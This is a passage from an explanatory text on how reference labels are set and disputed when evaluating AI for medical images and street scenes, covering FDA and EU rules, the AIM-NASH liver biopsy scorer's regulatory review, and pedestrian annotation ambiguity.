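The AI in the knee experiment learned from the public labels but did not help make them. An AI could easily end up helping to make the labels it is tested on, though. Annotation is expensive, so a developer might show annotators an AI's suggestions to save time, then use their final answers as labels for testing that same AI.

Suppose annotators working alone agree with an AI on 60 of 100 doubtful images. After seeing its suggestions, they adopt its answer on half of the other 40. The AI now matches 80 of the 100 labels, although it classifies the images no better than before. If it was wrong on ten of the images where the annotators switched to its answer, those ten mistakes are scored as correct, and a more accurate competitor that got them right loses ten points. A new version trained on these labels would learn the same mistakes.

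Measuring agreement among the annotators would not reveal the problem, because people who follow the same suggestions agree with one another. The ASCO Post's *Use of AI Assistance to Improve HER2 Breast Cancer Classifications* reports that concordance among pathologists rose from 0.506 without AI to 0.798 with it. Concordance would have risen in much the same way if the pathologists had just been copying the AI's errors. They probably were not, because their accuracy against reference scores also rose, from 89.1 to 96.1 per cent.

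Olayinka recommends that developers report whether annotators saw an AI's suggestions, and whether those suggestions came from the AI being tested. A better precaution is to keep the people who set the reference standard away from the AI altogether, as the AIM-HER2 study did with its five experts. If that is too expensive, developers can record each annotator's answer before showing the suggestion and use that answer as the label. In the knee experiment, the students' first answers in the AI session matched the public labels 60.4 per cent of the time, the same as their answers in the session without AI.

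## What regulators ask of AI that reads medical images

A company that wants to sell AI for reading medical images generally has to show a regulator how well it works, and that includes explaining how it fixed the right answers. In the United States, most of these products reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A new type of low- or medium-risk device with no predicate can take the De Novo route instead. (Tools for use in drug trials, such as the liver biopsy scorer AIM-NASH, go through a separate process called qualification.)

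### The FDA's 2025 draft

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is general draft guidance on what companies should submit. It defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each patient or case. Evidence from current medical and regulatory practice has to support the choice of standard. A panel of experts can therefore qualify where doctors and regulators already rely on panels, much as Mermel observed.

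The FDA asks companies to describe how they set the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and how they handled equivocal or missing results. If clinicians set the standard, the FDA also asks how many there were, what qualifications they had, what grading protocol they followed, what they knew about each patient, whether they could see one another's answers, and how the company combined those answers.

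In this passage the agency asks only for a description of the uncertainty. A company could report that its three dermatologists often disagreed, then score its AI against their majority label as if they had been unanimous. The methods that Stutz and colleagues developed for skin photographs would account for the disagreement in the score, but a company could answer every item on the list without using them.

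The FDA also asks how much the clinicians' answers vary, and whether that variation is within "commonly accepted standards" for the task. This helps identify an unusually inconsistent panel, but offers little protection when the whole profession is inconsistent. Pathologists matched the reference panel on fewer than half of the breast biopsies with atypia, so a company's experts could disagree a great deal about atypia and still be typical of their profession.

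The FDA recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions. Adjudication can still follow, as in Duggan and colleagues' experiment. The agency's list doesn't specifically mention whether annotators saw an AI's suggestions, although a company should arguably disclose this when it describes what information the clinicians received. It would be better for the FDA to ask about this directly, in line with Olayinka's recommendation.

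Under the draft, companies may remove incorrect or incomplete data from the training set, but they should process test data only in ways that match what the device will encounter in real use, and they should justify any exclusions on that basis. A company that dropped every slide on which its experts disagreed would have trouble justifying this unless its device also left such slides unread.

None of this is binding. The FDA uses "should" in its guidance to mean that something is recommended, and it marked this draft "not for implementation". There is no final version yet. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's lower-priority list, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing it had become a top priority for the following 12 months. In August, the FDA (2026) asked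 for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, and it also plans to draft advice on the technology.

### Panel, biopsy or follow-up

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a final FDA guidance document for radiology, covers computer-assisted detection software, which marks suspicious areas on a scan for a doctor to look at. The guidance doesn't cover software that gives a diagnosis or moves urgent cases up the queue.

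A company can base its reference standard on a biopsy or laboratory test, a follow-up scan or other follow-up examination, the output of another device, or the judgement of reviewing clinicians. The FDA doesn't rank these options or state when clinicians' judgement is enough and when a biopsy is necessary. It asks the company to explain its choice, and recommends submitting the study plan for review before the study starts.

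In an appendix, the FDA warns that the ground truth is incomplete if nobody follows up the patients whose first result was negative. Breast screening programmes have the same problem with the women they send home. This suggests that a company whose software looks for cancer should have a good reason for relying on a panel to decide which patients are healthy. The warning matters less for software that marks something a doctor can check on the same image, such as the position of a tube.

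The FDA says that panel members should not also be readers in the study that tests the software, because they would tend to agree with labels they helped write. In a companion document on 510(k) submissions, it notes that how a company sets the reference standard can affect the reported performance, and advises companies to fix the method before the evaluation begins. Otherwise, a company could try a majority vote, unanimity and the any-reader rule, and report whichever made its software look best.

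Companies also have to decide when a mark on the image counts as a hit. Suppose the panel outlines a square lesion 20 millimetres across, and the software draws a square 10 millimetres across inside it. The overlap is 100 per cent of the software's mark but only 25 per cent of the total area the two squares cover. If a hit requires 50 per cent overlap, the mark counts as a hit under the first measure but not the second. The FDA lists both measures as common and asks companies to justify their choice and fix it in advance.

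### How some cleared devices got their labels

Yujan Shrestha is a physician and engineer at Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions. He has compiled a list of devices the FDA has allowed on the market, grouped by how their makers set the reference standard. The table gives four examples, as he describes them.

| Device | Reference standard | Rule for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| HeartFlow FFRct, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan | Pressure measured inside the artery | None needed |
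| Optellum Virtual Nodule Clinic, which estimates the cancer risk of lung nodules | Biopsy or surgery, or at least two years of follow-up scans | None needed |
| Aidoc BriefCase, which flags urgent scans | Two radiologists | A third radiologist breaks ties |
| Breast density software (submission K222275) | Five readers | The median grade |

The standards fit what each product is meant to do. Optellum's software estimates whether a nodule is cancer, which a biopsy or two years of scans can usually settle. Aidoc's software alerts doctors to findings a radiologist would want to see quickly, so radiologists' opinions are a reasonable test. Breast density grades describe how a mammogram looks, so no later event can show that a grade was wrong.

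HeartFlow's standard still includes a convention. Doctors divide the blood pressure beyond a narrowing by the pressure before it, and the company counted a ratio of 0.80 or lower as disease. This cutoff settles each patient's label without a vote, but it gives opposite labels to two patients with ratios of 0.80 and 0.81, whose arteries are almost the same.

Shrestha advises companies to use pathology or another objective diagnosis whenever they can. He says that disagreement among experts can make a device "perform worse on paper", and that "it is hard to argue with the pathology result." However, the breast biopsy study suggests that pathologists also disagree with one another, at least about borderline tissue.

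When a company needs a panel, he considers two readers plus a third for disputes the cheapest option, but warns that the FDA may want something stronger. His middle option is to have three people read every case and take the majority. He considers three independent readings, followed by a meeting about the disputed cases, the safest way to get past the regulator. His firm guarantees clients a submission within three months, so his advice is aimed at clearing the FDA quickly and cheaply rather than at finding the labels closest to the truth.

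Having an independent third reader assess every case, rather than only the disputed ones, doesn't change a yes-or-no label, but it reveals more disagreement. If 60 per cent of radiologists would call an X-ray abnormal, the first two readers will agree on it 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and the company's records will then show no dispute. All three readers will agree only 28 per cent of the time. A company that has to report how much its experts differ will get a better estimate by paying for a third reading of every case.

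Measurements also need a threshold above which a disagreement goes to human review. Shrestha gives differences of more than 5 millimetres or 10 per cent as examples. He acknowledges that precedents and justifications for such thresholds are hard to find, so he usually uses the same kind of threshold for every project.

### What counts as passing

The 2022 guidance sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The company sets its own success criteria in the study plan, usually as a comparison. For some kinds of detection software, including software that marks breast cancers on mammograms or nodules on chest X-rays, US regulations require evidence that doctors perform better with it.

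The usual test is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which a group of doctors reads a set of images with and without the software. If they do this in separate sessions, the FDA recommends leaving at least four weeks between them so that the doctors don't remember the images. It also suggests measuring how well the doctors rank diseased images above healthy ones and recording their decisions, such as whether to recall a patient. Together, these measures help separate an improvement in skill from a change in how readily the doctors call an image abnormal.

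Companies also test the software on its own. The FDA recommends running the new device and its predicate on the same images if possible, or on a similar set if not. But even if the patients are similar, the scores may not be comparable when different experts set the labels. Duggan and colleagues' two panels often gave different answers for the same X-rays, even after discussion.

The FDA lets companies add difficult cases, which makes a smaller study more informative, but companies may not choose cases according to how the software performed on them. Difficult cases often divide experts, so adding them makes the choice of panel more important. If the share of X-rays that divide radiologists 60 to 40 rose from a tenth to half, the best possible AI's expected score would fall from 96.5 to 82.4 per cent.

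### Can the panel change which method wins?

Comparing doctors with and without the software helps because both sets of readings are scored against the same labels, including the wrong ones. But the choice of labels can still reverse the result. Suppose three experts look at 100 spots on lung scans. All three think that 60 of the spots need following up, and only one or two think so about the other 40. Without the software, a radiologist marks 51 of the 60 and 10 of the 40. With it, the radiologist marks 57 of the 60 and 30 of the 40. If the labels count a spot as needing follow-up only when all three experts think so, the software lowers the number of correct readings from 81 to 67. If one expert is enough, it raises the number from 61 to 87.

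| A spot needs follow-up if | Correct without software | Correct with software |
|---|---|---|
| All three experts think so | 81 | 67 |
| At least one expert thinks so | 61 | 87 |

The software makes the radiologist mark more spots of every kind. Whether that is a fault or a benefit depends on whether the 40 disputed spots are harmless.

Miller, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2004), in *Gold standards and expert panels*, tested whether the choice of reference standard affected the results of a real study. Fifteen readers had interpreted CT scans from 90 cases with and without detection software, and the reference standard was the unanimous opinion of three experienced panellists. The researchers repeated the analysis with other definitions of the truth, and with new panels made by picking one, two or three of the panellists at random. The scores changed by similar amounts with and without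 the software, so the difference between them changed little.

That is reassuring about this study, but it doesn't show that comparisons are always safe. In the Hungarian knee experiment, AI help had a significant benefit only when judged against labels from the collection the AI had learned from. A comparison is probably most reliable when the software has no connection with the people who set the standard, so it makes sense to use different experts for the training and test labels.

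The choice of panel should also widen the margin of error. Suppose doctors' accuracy rises by 4.5 percentage points with the software, and the choice of doctors and images gives this figure a standard error of 2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.4, so the improvement is statistically significant. If the choice of panel adds an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the total is √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points. The interval then runs from −0.4 to 9.4 and includes zero.

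Miller and colleagues observed that published intervals generally don't account for uncertainty from the choice of panellists. The FDA now recommends including this "truth variability" when appropriate, but doesn't prescribe a method. One way to estimate it is to resample the panellists, as Miller and colleagues did, but the estimate is rough with only three people to draw from. If all three had an unusually strict threshold, every resampled panel would share it and the interval would still be too narrow.

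### "Needs action" and "has disease"

Miller and colleagues' panellists judged whether a finding was actionable, meaning that a doctor should do something about it, rather than whether it was cancer. Doctors rarely biopsy small lung nodules, so most nodules have no tissue diagnosis to use.

*Validation of a deep learning computer aided system*, a test of software that finds lung nodules on CT scans, defines a nodule as actionable if a majority of the panel marked it as a nodule and either its largest diameter was between 5 and 30 millimetres or its volume was at least 80 cubic millimetres. By this definition, the software should find a harmless 8-millimetre nodule but need not find a 3-millimetre cancer.

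This is a sensible requirement for software that points out nodules to a doctor, since the doctor can't tell at that stage which ones are dangerous. But a sensitivity of 90 per cent for actionable nodules doesn't mean the software finds 90 per cent of lung cancers. Most of the nodules in the test might be harmless, and the software might do worse on the few that aren't. To make a claim about cancer, a company needs biopsies or follow-up, as Optellum used.

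In the same study, the researchers handled the equivocal cases the FDA asks about by counting a software mark as neither right nor wrong if only one reader had seen the nodule. This avoids penalising software for detecting more than the panel did, as happened with the faint pneumothorax in the earlier example. But the score doesn't show how often the software marks things that most radiologists would dismiss, and a doctor who uses it will have to look at every one of those marks.

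### The European Union's demand for error-free data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The rule was originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

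The Act does not define "error." This hardly matters for slips, which a second reader or a round of discussion can usually correct. It matters much more for a biopsy on the border between atypia and carcinoma in situ. Defining an error as any label that differs from the panel's would let a company eliminate errors just by appointing a panel and adopting its answers. But if an error is a label that differs from the patient's true condition, nobody can show that the labels for such biopsies comply.

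Removing the disputed biopsies would make the data look cleaner, but it would leave them less complete and less representative, and the same article requires both qualities as far as the intended purpose needs them. The more workable reading is that companies should correct slips and keep a record of honest disagreements. Article 10 gives this reading some support, because it also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A company could state there that a label of "atypia" means that two of three named specialists chose it, and report how often the third did not.

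## Liver biopsies: how European and US regulators accepted an AI scorer

In 2025, European and US regulators accepted an AI tool that scores liver biopsies in drug trials, even though pathologists often disagree about the right scores. The trials test drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. MASH can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer and death, but it progresses slowly, so regulators let companies seek early approval based on biopsies taken before and during treatment.

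### Why a single point matters

Pathologists score four features of each biopsy. They grade fat and inflammation from 0 to 3 and ballooning (the swelling of damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2. They stage fibrosis, or scarring, from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis.

A typical trial admits patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis who have at least one point for each of the other features and at least four points in total. Investigators then count the patients whose fibrosis improves by at least one stage without their MASH getting worse. They also count those who have no ballooning and little or no inflammation left, provided their fibrosis has not worsened. A single point can decide whether a patient enters the trial and whether the drug appears to have worked.

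Scoring errors also make a drug's effect harder to detect. Suppose fibrosis truly improves in 30 per cent of patients on a drug and 15 per cent on a placebo, but the readings are wrong for one in five of the patients who improved and one in five of those who didn't. The trial will record improvement in 38 per cent of the drug group (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2) and 29 per cent of the placebo group. The difference shrinks from 15 points to 9, and the trial needs more than three times as many patients to detect it.

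The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed earlier measurements of agreement in its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). Davison and colleagues (2020) and Newsome and colleagues (2021) compared single readers. Sanyal and colleagues (2021) had two panels of three experts score the same 100 biopsies. The table gives linearly weighted kappas, which penalise a disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two scores.

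| Feature | Single readers (Davison) | Single readers (Newsome) | Two panels of three (Sanyal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.61 | 0.63–0.76 | 0.83 |
| Inflammation | 0.33 | 0.38–0.39 | 0.46 |
| Ballooning | 0.52 | 0.41–0.61 | 0.51 |
| Fibrosis | 0.48 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.71 |

The groups read different biopsies, so the comparison is rough, but panels seem to help with every feature except ballooning. In an experiment mentioned in PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), experts marked about a hundred possibly ballooned cells on one slide and all agreed on only one, which suggests why ballooning is the exception.

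### What AIM-NASH does

PathAI, which also makes the HER2 scoring tool AIM-HER2, developed AIM-NASH to make these scores more consistent. PathAI (2025) calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist in its announcement of the European decision.

The software works in two steps, which Iyer, Juyal and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*. Image-recognition models first label each pixel of the scanned slide as fat, inflammation, scar tissue and so on. A second set of models then converts the pattern of labels into a score for each of the four features. According to EMA, 76 pathologists outlined examples for the first step, and ten supplied whole-slide scores for the second.

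Those ten pathologists differed in how strictly they scored. During training, the software estimated each one's tendency to score high or low, and it leaves these tendencies out when it scores a new slide. If one pathologist usually scored ballooning half a point higher than the others, the software would leave out that extra half point. It cannot correct for a habit that all ten share, because nothing in the training scores distinguishes such a habit from the disease.

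In a trial, one pathologist checks that the sample is good enough to read, looks for signs of other diseases, and reviews the AI's scores next to the slide. Coloured overlays show where the software found each feature. The pathologist must then accept or reject each score.

The AI's score stands even if the pathologist's own score differs from it by one point. Only a difference of two points or more counts as a rejection, which sends the slide to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final.

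In the validation study, pathologists disagreed with the AI by one point on 15 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points on fewer than 2 per cent. A pathologist who sees stage 3 fibrosis where the AI reports stage 2 can't change the score, even though a one-stage change counts as success in a trial. The rule is meant to stop individual pathologists' habits from affecting the scores again.

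### The validation study

*Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pathologists using AIM-NASH matched a panel as well as pathologists working alone did. The study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials, including some from patients the trials had turned away.

1. Two panels of expert liver pathologists set the reference standard, and each panel scored about half of the biopsies. Two members read each biopsy, and a third broke any ties.
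2. Eight liver pathologists from PathAI's network scored the biopsies without AI. At least three of them read each one.
3. Six expert liver pathologists worked with AIM-NASH under the accept-or-reject rule, producing one final score per feature for each biopsy.
4. The investigators calculated each group's kappa with the panel and subtracted the unassisted figure from the assisted one. To show non-inferiority, the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference had to lie above −0.1.

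PathAI gave two reasons for the margin of 0.1. Researchers often describe kappas in bands 0.2 wide, such as "moderate" for 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.1 is half a band. Kappa also varied by roughly 0.1 between different pairs of experts in an earlier test. EMA accepted this, but the margin is much more generous for inflammation, where it is about a third of the unassisted readers' kappa, than for fat, where it is about a seventh.

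| Feature | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| Inflammation | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) |

AIM-NASH passed for all four features. It improved agreement with the panel on inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists disagree most, but made almost no difference for fat or fibrosis.

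The pathologists' review added little, which isn't surprising, since they could overrule so few of the scores. When the investigators scored the same biopsies with the software alone, its kappas with the panel were 0.68 for fat, 0.42 for inflammation, 0.56 for ballooning and 0.64 for fibrosis.

### What worried the European reviewers

EMA sent PathAI two rounds of questions, in October 2023 and January 2024, and later published the answers. Its most basic objection was that the study used the wrong comparison. In a trial, AIM-NASH and one pathologist would replace a panel, so evidence that they do as well as a single unassisted pathologist is of little use in judging what the trial would lose without the panel.

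PathAI responded with a new analysis that combined three unassisted pathologists' scores for each biopsy, using the score that at least two gave, or the middle one if all three differed. These combined scores matched the reference panel better than the AI-assisted scores did on fat (0.74 against 0.68), fibrosis (0.72 against 0.66) and, slightly, inflammation (0.44 against 0.42). The AI-assisted scores were better on ballooning (0.56 against 0.52). All four differences met the 0.1 margin, and EMA found the result reassuring. The analysis suggests that on fibrosis, a pathologist using AIM-NASH does about as well as one unassisted pathologist and somewhat less well than three whose scores are combined.

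PathAI also argued that little would be lost by giving up panels as the standard, because two panels agree with each other only about as well as two individual experts do. This argument depended on comparing linear kappas for Sanyal's panels with kappas for individual experts from two studies by Kleiner and colleagues, which the company mistakenly believed were also linear. PathAI corrected the mistake in its second *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2024), which said that Kleiner's kappas used quadratic weights. Quadratic weights usually produce higher kappas. On the five-stage fibrosis scale, a one-stage disagreement counts as a quarter of the worst possible disagreement under linear weights, but only a sixteenth under quadratic weights.

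With quadratic weights for both, the panels did better than the individual experts in Kleiner's larger study on every feature:

| Feature | Individual experts (Kleiner, 2019) | Two panels of three (Sanyal) |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Inflammation | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Ballooning | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Fibrosis | 0.75 | 0.82 |

These figures also come from different biopsies, so they don't prove that panels are more consistent, but they no longer support the claim that panels are no better. PathAI repeated that claim in the same document anyway, and EMA's final opinion still describes Kleiner's kappas as linear.

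### The trouble with early fibrosis

The reviewers also worried about the tool's performance in mild disease. Only about 16 per cent of the fibrosis slides used to train the image-recognition models were from stages 0 to 2. When EMA asked for separate results by stage, PathAI reported that assisted pathologists agreed with the panel on 34.7 per cent of the biopsies that the panel had put in stage 1, compared with 60.0 per cent for unassisted pathologists. At stage 3, assisted pathologists agreed with the panel more often than unassisted ones (79.4 per cent against 66.7 per cent), but they also assigned stage 3 to more biopsies that the panel had put in other stages.

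The EMA called it debatable whether the poor result at stage 1 was due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 18 to 34 percentage points. The problem did not show in the overall kappa for fibrosis because gains at other stages offset it.

A trial that admits only stages 2 and 3 would therefore get a different set of patients. The panel put 943 of the biopsies in those stages and the assisted pathologists put 944 there, but only 804 biopsies were in both groups. The assisted pathologists left out 139 that the panel would have admitted and let in 140 that it would have excluded, 77 of them from stage 1.

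PathAI then checked whether this affected the measurement of a drug's success, using patients from two trials who had biopsies at two different times. The panel found that fibrosis had improved in 21.2 per cent of them, compared with 24.4 per cent for both the assisted pathologists and the average unassisted pathologist. The company concluded that the staging differences had no noticeable effect on response rates.

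Pathologists can report similar totals and still disagree about individual patients. AIM-NASH brought readings no closer to the panel's on whether a patient had improved, which is one of the main questions a trial has to answer. The assisted pathologists agreed with the panel 77.7 per cent of the time, and the average unassisted pathologist 79.2 per cent. Since most patients did not improve, chance alone would produce about 65 per cent agreement at the reported rates of improvement, so the assisted pathologists' kappa is only about 0.37.

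### What satisfied EMA

The reviewers also had concerns about laboratories. PathAI had aimed to show that AIM-NASH would give the same score more than 85 per cent of the time when three sites scanned the same slide. The observed rates were 85 to 91 per cent, but only the figure for ballooning was clearly above the target. PathAI pointed out that unassisted pathologists agreed with one another only 45 to 70 per cent of the time, and that in a real trial the pathologist can ask for a new scan. EMA accepted this but advised standardising staining and scanning in trials.

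EMA also looked at drug trials that researchers had rescored with AIM-NASH alone. In a trial of resmetirom, the software found that MASH had resolved without worsening fibrosis in 26 per cent of treated patients and 7 per cent of those on placebo. One pathologist had found 25 and 6 per cent, and another 21 and 3 per cent. In other trials the software sometimes made a drug look better and sometimes worse, so EMA saw no sign of a systematic bias towards finding that drugs work.

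EMA adopted its opinion in February 2025. Qualification allows EMA to accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid when a company applies for drug approval. The opinion covers only the current, locked version of the software, used with slides scanned on one scanner model. Drug companies must report any later changes to the tool, and EMA advises them to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on how they handle rejected scores. PathAI promised to monitor how often pathologists disagree with the AI by one or two points, and to collect more biopsies showing mild disease.

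### The FDA's decision

On 8 December 2025, AIM-NASH became the first AI tool that the FDA qualified for drug development (FDA, 2025). The FDA said it qualified the tool because pathologists using it agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. The EMA had made a stronger claim, that scores from one pathologist using AIM-NASH vary less than those from a panel of three.

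According to the FDA's announcement, pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation" and review the whole slide before accepting or rejecting the scores. Under the procedure PathAI described to EMA, however, they would be responsible for one-point differences that they could not correct.

### Is matching a pathologist enough?

The FDA's criterion has the advantage of not requiring a perfect reference standard, since assisted and unassisted pathologists are scored against the same imperfect labels. An absolute requirement, such as a kappa of 0.8, would be unreasonable for inflammation, where even Sanyal's two expert panels reached only 0.46, so the assisted pathologists' 0.42 is respectable.

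But a tool can also pass because the pathologists it is compared with do badly. In an earlier test on 607 biopsies, the software alone had a kappa of 0.41 with the panel on inflammation, and unassisted pathologists had 0.40. In the larger study, the software had about 0.42, but unassisted pathologists had only 0.30. The software's agreement with the panel had hardly changed, so its superiority on inflammation came from the pathologists' lower agreement.

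EMA asked about this, and PathAI replied that the larger study included more varied biopsies. If those biopsies were harder to read, the fact that the software did as well as before is much stronger evidence in its favor than if the comparison pathologists were simply less consistent with the panel. The kappas don't show which explanation is right. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by having the same pathologists read both sets of biopsies.

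More seriously, the criterion can't detect errors that the AI shares with the panel. PathAI had a version of this problem when three pathologists checked the overlays on 160 small areas of tissue. One saw ballooning in 69 per cent of the areas, while the others saw it in 58 and 44 per cent. The first pathologist was counting a type of cell that neither the other two nor the AI recognised as ballooned. That pathologist's lower ratings helped put the overlays below the required standard for ballooning, but EMA accepted the explanation that experts have no agreed definition of the feature.

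If agreement is the criterion, the first pathologist is the outlier. But if the disputed cells are a sign of liver damage, the AI and the other two pathologists are missing it.

### Consistency is not validity

AIM-NASH's strongest results are for consistency. When several assisted pathologists scored the same 79 slides, every pair agreed perfectly on inflammation (a kappa of 1). Pairs of unassisted pathologists had kappas between −0.05 and 0.47. In the main study, however, the assisted pathologists' kappa with the panel on inflammation was only 0.42.

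Much of this consistency follows from the rules, because the software always gives the same score to the same image and a pathologist who disagrees by one point can't change that score. Consistency alone doesn't make the scores useful, since software that gave every biopsy a 1 for inflammation would be just as consistent.

Consistency is still valuable in a drug trial, because the trial measures change. If a tool puts every patient's fibrosis one stage too high at both visits, it measures the change correctly. With human readers, a patient might seem to improve because the pathologist who read the second biopsy tends to give lower scores.

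Errors that vary from patient to patient don't cancel out in this way, even if they are repeatable. In the invented trial at the start of this section, a tool that misjudged one in five patients, and the same ones every time, would still shrink the drug's apparent effect from 15 points to 9. Scoring the slides again would give the same result, so it wouldn't expose the errors.

The rescored trials are better evidence of validity, because random errors rarely produce a difference between treated patients and those on placebo. If AIM-NASH finds such a difference, the drug has probably changed something in the liver that the software can detect. But the drug could have changed how the cells look while doing little for the patient's health. PathAI told EMA that a drug that works in a new way might present new challenges for the algorithm, which was one of its reasons for keeping a pathologist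 involved.

### Do the scores predict what happens to patients?

The best test of validity is whether the scores predict cirrhosis, liver failure or death. The title of a 2015 paper by Angulo and colleagues, which EMA cites, says that fibrosis, "but no other histologic features", is associated with patients' long-term outcomes. If that is right, AIM-NASH left agreement unchanged on fibrosis, the feature that matters most for those outcomes, while improving it on two that matter less.

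Iyer and colleagues, most of whom worked for PathAI or the drug company Gilead, compared the software's fibrosis scores with what later happened to patients in two trials. They tested both the usual whole-number stages and a continuous version, in which a patient might score 3.6 instead of 3. As in the retinal study, they measured the chance of ranking a patient whose disease progressed above one whose disease did not, which would be 0.5 if the ranking were random.

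| Outcome | Whole-number stages | Continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with stage 3 fibrosis developed cirrhosis | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Patients with cirrhosis had a serious liver problem | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The continuous scores were better, but neither version predicted outcomes well, partly because each trial's patients had started at about the same stage, so their scores could not differ much. Iyer and colleagues also used the continuous scores to divide patients into fast and slow progressors, and the two groups' outcomes differed significantly. But they chose the cutoffs that made this difference largest in those same patients, so the result needs to be confirmed in others. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how large a drop in the continuous score would benefit a patient.

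This analysis compared two versions of the AI's score, so it doesn't show whether the AI predicts outcomes better or worse than a panel of pathologists. A fairer test would have the AI and a panel score the same biopsies from a long trial, then compare their predictions with the patients' later health. The result for continuous scores is also weak evidence about the tool that regulators qualified, which reports fibrosis only in whole stages.

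## Street scenes: labelling pedestrians that annotators cannot agree on

Developers train and test the vision software of self-driving cars on street photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. Annotators need no medical training to recognise a pedestrian, but they still disagree when one appears as a dark smudge between two parked vans.

Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, describe a collection of more than 47,300 images from 31 European cities, with over 238,200 labelled people. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, used these images to study what happens to a pedestrian detector when developers leave out the people whom annotators would disagree about.

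### Is it a person, and is the person a pedestrian?

Schwirten and colleagues describe two sources of ambiguity. One is the image, which may not contain enough information to show whether a person is present when the figure is far away, blurred, badly lit or mostly behind a car.

Annotators also disagree about the boundary between classes. They usually label someone who is walking or standing as a pedestrian and someone on a bicycle or scooter as a rider, but this doesn't make clear how to label a cyclist waiting at a red light. A common rule is that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, but annotators can't apply it when a parked car hides the person's feet. The instructions could name a default class for such cases, but annotators start to forget the rules as the instructions get longer.

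The correct label for a cyclist depends on the dataset. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the LLVIP dataset counts riders as pedestrians, while CityPersons has separate classes for pedestrians, riders, sitting people and people in unusual postures.

Braun and colleagues usually count a rider marked by a pedestrian detector as neither a correct detection nor a false alarm. Their main measure is the miss rate, the share of labelled people that a detector fails to find, averaged over settings that allow from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image. When they counted marked riders as false alarms, one detector's average miss rate rose from 9.4 to 11.0 per cent.

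### Scoring the ambiguity

To measure ambiguity, Schwirten and colleagues start by asking annotators whether each box shows a human being. Annotators can answer "yes", "no" or that they cannot tell.

ambiguity = 1 − (share who answered yes or no) × 2 × |share of those answers that were yes − ½|

If six of ten annotators say yes, two say no and two cannot tell, eight of the ten gave an answer, a share of 0.8. Six of those eight said yes, a share of 0.75, which is 0.25 away from an even split. The ambiguity is 1 − 0.8 × 2 × 0.25, or 0.6. If nobody can tell, the ambiguity is 1.

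The formula simplifies to 1 minus the difference between the yes and no counts, divided by the number of annotators. Very different sets of answers can therefore get the same score:

| Yes | No | Cannot tell | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 |

Everyone who gave an answer in the second row saw a person, while most annotators in the third saw something else. A car has more reason to slow down in the second row's scene, so developers should keep all three counts, as a label distribution does, and not just the score.

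The score also misses the second source of ambiguity. If annotators can't tell whether a cyclist has a foot on the ground, they will still all say that the cyclist is human, so the score will be 0.

### Predicted disagreement

The EuroCity Persons dataset has only one published label per person, and Schwirten and colleagues needed more answers to calculate their scores. They used a neural network to predict how a crowd of annotators would have answered, rather than collecting the extra answers.

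In *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues asked online gamers, in exchange for in-game currency, whether they saw a human being in each of 32,711 boxes from EuroCity Persons images. They collected 20 answers per box and trained a neural network to predict those answers from the picture.

On new images, the network's top answer matched the crowd's most common answer 91.8 per cent of the time, but always predicting "yes" would have matched it 83 per cent of the time. Of the boxes for which "cannot tell" was the most common answer, the network identified only 55 per cent. It also tended to overestimate ambiguity, which Klugmann and colleagues measured with a slightly different formula. The pruning experiment therefore probably removed some people whom real annotators would have agreed about and kept others whom they would have disputed.

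Two of the pruning study's four authors, including the first, work for Quality Match, a data-labelling company that also helped develop the network. The company has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of label checking is useful.

### What happened when the ambiguous people were removed

Schwirten and colleagues trained one detector on all the labelled people and another only on those with a predicted ambiguity below 0.65. They tested both detectors on everyone in the test set, then on only the people below 0.65, and then on only those below 0.5. The person with six yes answers, two noes and two "cannot tells" would be included at the 0.65 limit but not at 0.5.

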